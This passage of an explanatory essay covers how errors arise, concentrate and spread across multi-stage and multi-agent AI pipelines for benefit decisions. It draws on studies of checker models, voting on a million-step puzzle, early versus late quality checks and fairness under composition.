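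The gate stopped about half of the extracted values but still let many errors through. The researchers audited 112 accepted values from three papers and found 30 defective (27 percent). Simple checks caught 21 of the 30, mainly by applying the laws of crystal symmetry, which rule out some values even when a paper seems to report them clearly. Three papers is a small sample, and errors within a paper may share a cause, so the 27 percent is less certain than it would be for 112 independent values. But the result fits the evidence from AI reviewers that a checker does better when it consults something other than the text the decider has read.

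Stricter extraction didn't solve the problem on its own. The researchers tried adding a stage that read images of the pages. This raised the share of hand-read values that the pipeline found from 37 to 43 percent, but the share of the pipeline's values that were correct fell from 46 to 38 percent, so they rejected the change.

These figures show how many errors came out of the pipeline, but not how many the later stages added. A wrong label may arise in the extraction stage and survive to the end. To separate inherited errors from new ones, testers can run a later stage twice, once on the real output of the earlier stages and once on the same output after people have corrected it. If the stage gets 12 percent of cases wrong with real input and 8 percent with corrected input, the earlier stages account for 4 percentage points and the stage's own mistakes for the other 8. An agency needs to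 know this before it decides which stage to fix.

### When a later stage selects the errors

Some stages concentrate errors without making any new ones. In a controlled test with known answers, Manoj and colleagues found that 89 percent of the twenty largest values in the uncleaned data were errors. A misplaced decimal point can easily produce a huge number, and a search for the best material starts with the largest values.

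Fraud detection works the same way because it looks for the largest discrepancies. Suppose a program reads 100,000 wage records and gets 99.5 percent of them right, but reads the other 500 as ten times their true value. Another 500 people have concealed large earnings. If the next stage flags the 1,000 biggest gaps between reported and recorded income, half the people it flags are innocent. An error rate of 0.5 percent in the reading stage has led to an error rate of 50 percent in the list of suspects, even though the flagging stage worked as designed.

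In the same test, the researchers' combined checks caught 81 percent of the errors, and 85 percent of the values they flagged were wrong. A prediction model trained on the cleaned data was within about 3 percent of the accuracy of one trained on error-free data. An agency could similarly check wages against plausible limits before it ranks people by suspicion.

### Checks between stages

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses one stage's output to find mistakes in the stage before it. The researchers prepared the peer reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers as a standard for judging AI reviewers. Language models split each review into single opinions and sort these into 23 categories. If the splitting stage leaves two opinions joined, the sorting stage will often assign the result to two categories, so the researchers split and sort those items again. This takes little extra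 work because it focuses on items with two categories, but it can't detect joined opinions that belong in the same category.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured a checker inside a pipeline more directly in *Jev-LiteMAS*. A small decision model reviews intermediate work and either passes it or sends it to a larger language model, which accepts it or explains what needs fixing. When the researchers inserted errors, the small model detected 91 to 95 percent of the corrupted cases. Repairing that share of errors at every stage of the ten-stage pipeline above would leave 96 to 98 percent of cases correct.

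That is an upper limit for this design. Inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, and the larger model can accept bad work that the cheap one has correctly flagged. If it accepted one in ten of those correctly flagged errors, the share of errors caught would fall to between 82 and 86 percent. The larger model also never receives the errors that the cheap one passes, so it can reduce false alarms but can't improve detection. The design makes sense for its main aim, saving money. To find unfamiliar errors, an agency would also have to send the larger model a random sample of the work that passed.

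### How AI agents pass errors to one another

Developers increasingly divide a task among several AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as web search. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of organising these agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and programming, in 260 combinations with equal computing budgets.

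| Arrangement | Tasks solved | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, answers simply joined | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that exchange and debate answers | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column does not mean that separate agents make 17 times as many mistakes as one agent, because the single agent failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900 percent. By a theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), if n agents work on separate parts of a task, make independent errors at the same rate, and any one error spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. The main comparison used at most four agents, so under those assumptions a team would fail at most four times as often.

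The amplification factor is an estimate, from the agents' activity logs, of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. It is hard to interpret, because the researchers' classification of errors lists no coordination failures for the separate agents, which had nothing to coordinate. The researchers estimate that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The average success rates in the table imply a ratio of about 1.2 for separate agents and close to 1 for the other three arrangements. The amplification factor had no significant effect of its own in the researchers' model of what determines success (p = 0.66).

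The study also found that separate agents left out a fact they needed in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent under a coordinator, which could compare everyone's work. The benefit of a team depended on the task. Using a team with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. It lowered the rate from 56.8 to 28.2 percent on a planning game in which each move depended on the last. Gathering evidence for a disability claim from several hospitals looks more like the financial task, while applying Social Security's five questions in order looks more like the game.

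A coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a mistake in a group of agents much as epidemiologists model an infection. In the early rounds, the error spreads if:

β·ρ > δ

Here β is the rate at which an agent adopts an error from a contact, δ is the rate at which agents recover from it, and ρ measures how connected the group is. If every agent has the same number of contacts, ρ is that number. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, an error dies out when each agent has two contacts (βρ = 0.2) and spreads when each has four (βρ = 0.4). In the experiments, errors saturated groups quickly when the agents were highly connected or worked through a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised groups.

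This is compatible with the finding that coordinators stop errors from spreading, because a coordinator can stop a mistake it detects but passes any mistake it accepts to everybody. Meta's image bank spread an error this way after a reviewer added the police cartoon to it. The more an organisation routes through one component, the more thoroughly it should test that component for errors it would accept.

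### A million steps without an error

Voting is another way to stop errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a language model that made one error per 1,000 moves would make over 1,000 errors.

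The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Its instructions contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, and then went on to the next move. If each sample is right with probability p, the samples are independent, and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins is:

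1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9 percent and a lead of two votes, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 35 percent. A lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle perfectly.

The researchers also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers over about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly one time in ten. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the errors that can make voting fail, those where the first two votes on a move were both wrong.

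One move needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers that the researchers printed, the model had read one stack of disks from the wrong end and therefore chosen the same illegal move. But it described the resulting position in two different ways, and the system counted only exact matches. This split the votes for the illegal move, which may have helped the correct answer win. If the only options had been "approve" and "refuse", all the wrong votes would have gone to the same answer.

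### Voting on contested decisions

Voting worked on this puzzle mainly because the model was more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Other features also helped. Every move has one right answer, and the researchers supplied a correct strategy for finding it. The position of the disks contains everything the model needs. Because the researchers knew the answers, they could measure the error rate in advance. The errors were also mostly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both.

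Parts of a benefits decision have these features. Copying the gross pay from a payslip, counting the days before a deadline, and adding up twelve months of rent all have right answers that a decent model will usually produce. For these steps, voting takes little compute and is probably effective. If the ten stages at 95 percent were all steps like these, requiring a three-vote lead would raise the share of cases decided correctly from 60 percent to 99.9 percent.

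Whether a worker had good reason to resign is a different kind of question, because the parties may disagree about the facts, the file may lack a document, and lawyers may dispute what the rule requires. If a model misreads the rule nine times in ten, requiring a lead of three votes makes the wrong answer win 99.9 percent of the time, and more votes make the error more certain. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, but the experiments on correlated errors found that such models often share mistakes.

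The strategy matters even more, because a thousand copies of a model told to average income as Robodebt did would have agreed on nearly every debt. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested whether the system could follow a given plan, and they leave the choice of plan to future work. They also warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long process fail, and suggest rewording the question between votes to make shared errors less likely.

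Votes can still help with contested cases if the agency doesn't use them to make the decision. A close vote suggests that the file or the rule is unclear, so the agency could send the case to a person. A unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that the decision is right.

### Early and late checks

*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should check work before people spend time on it. The paper discusses image labelling for AI training, in which software draws boxes around the objects in a picture, a person corrects the boxes, and a reviewer approves the result. An extra automated check could run before the correction, after it or after the review.

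Their model multiplies the shares of errors that each step misses:

final error rate = e₀ × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃)

The software's error rate is e₀, and the three d's are the detection rates of the person, the reviewer and the extra check. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the extra check leaves the same number of errors wherever it runs, as long as its detection rate stays the same.

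Suppose the software makes 15,000 errors in 100,000 pictures, the person catches 60 percent of the errors that reach them, and the reviewer and the extra check each catch half. Whatever order these stages run in, 1,500 errors remain. The extra check removes 7,500 errors if it runs first, before anyone has worked on them, but only 1,500 if it runs last. Running it first saves labour, though Kothari and colleagues note that its false alarms can reduce the savings.

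The model leaves out new mistakes by the people. If they add 2,000 errors and the reviewer catches half, the early check leaves 2,500 errors in total and the late check leaves 2,000, because the early check can't catch errors made after it. Early checks therefore look best when most errors come from the first stage, and late checks when later stages add many more.

The researchers argue for early checks but acknowledge that they have not compared the same check at different points. They did find that timing gets little attention, with only two of 47 papers on label quality stating when the checking took place. They also cite software engineering, where estimates of the extra cost of finding a defect late range from 4 to 100 times, but those estimates may not apply to mislabelled pictures.

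One user of Social Security's Insight tool complained that most of its feedback came too late, which lends some support to checking early. Decision systems also have a reason to check early that picture labelling lacks, because a family may go without money for food before a late correction arrives. But some errors can't be found on the day of the decision because the evidence appears only later, as with a cancer diagnosed between screenings or a court ruling. An agency therefore needs both early and late checks.

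### Fair stages in an unfair pipeline

Errors can also affect some people more than others in ways that tests of individual stages don't reveal. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that combining algorithms that are each fair in isolation does not necessarily produce a fair system.

In an invented example, an agency runs an identity check and an income check, and pays only people who pass both. Each group below has 100 applicants, all entitled to the benefit.

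| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the identity check | 80 | 80 |
| Pass the income check | 80 | 80 |
| Pass both and get paid | 80 | 60 |

The identity check and the income check each pass 80 of the 100 people in each group, so an auditor who tested the checks separately would call them fair. But in group A, the same 20 people fail both checks, perhaps because they have no documents. In group B, 20 people lack identity papers and a different 20 lack payslips, so 40 are refused. The auditor would find the gap by testing the income check only on people who had passed the identity check, because it would pass all 80 from group A but only 60 of the 80 from group B.

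Dwork and Ilvento focus mainly on individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. A long pipeline can turn a small difference between two people into a large one. If one applicant has a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent stages and a very similar applicant has a 90 percent chance, each stage treats them almost alike, but their chances of passing all ten are about 60 and 35 percent.

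They also showed that designers can combine parts that look unfair into a fair system. Suppose the identity check passes 90 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, the income check does the reverse, and the two fail independently. Each group then has a 72 percent chance of payment. If an auditor saw only the identity check and had the agency raise group B's pass rate to 90 percent, group B's chance of payment would rise to 81 percent while group A's stayed at 72. More people would get the money they were due, but correcting that one stage would have created a gap between the groups.
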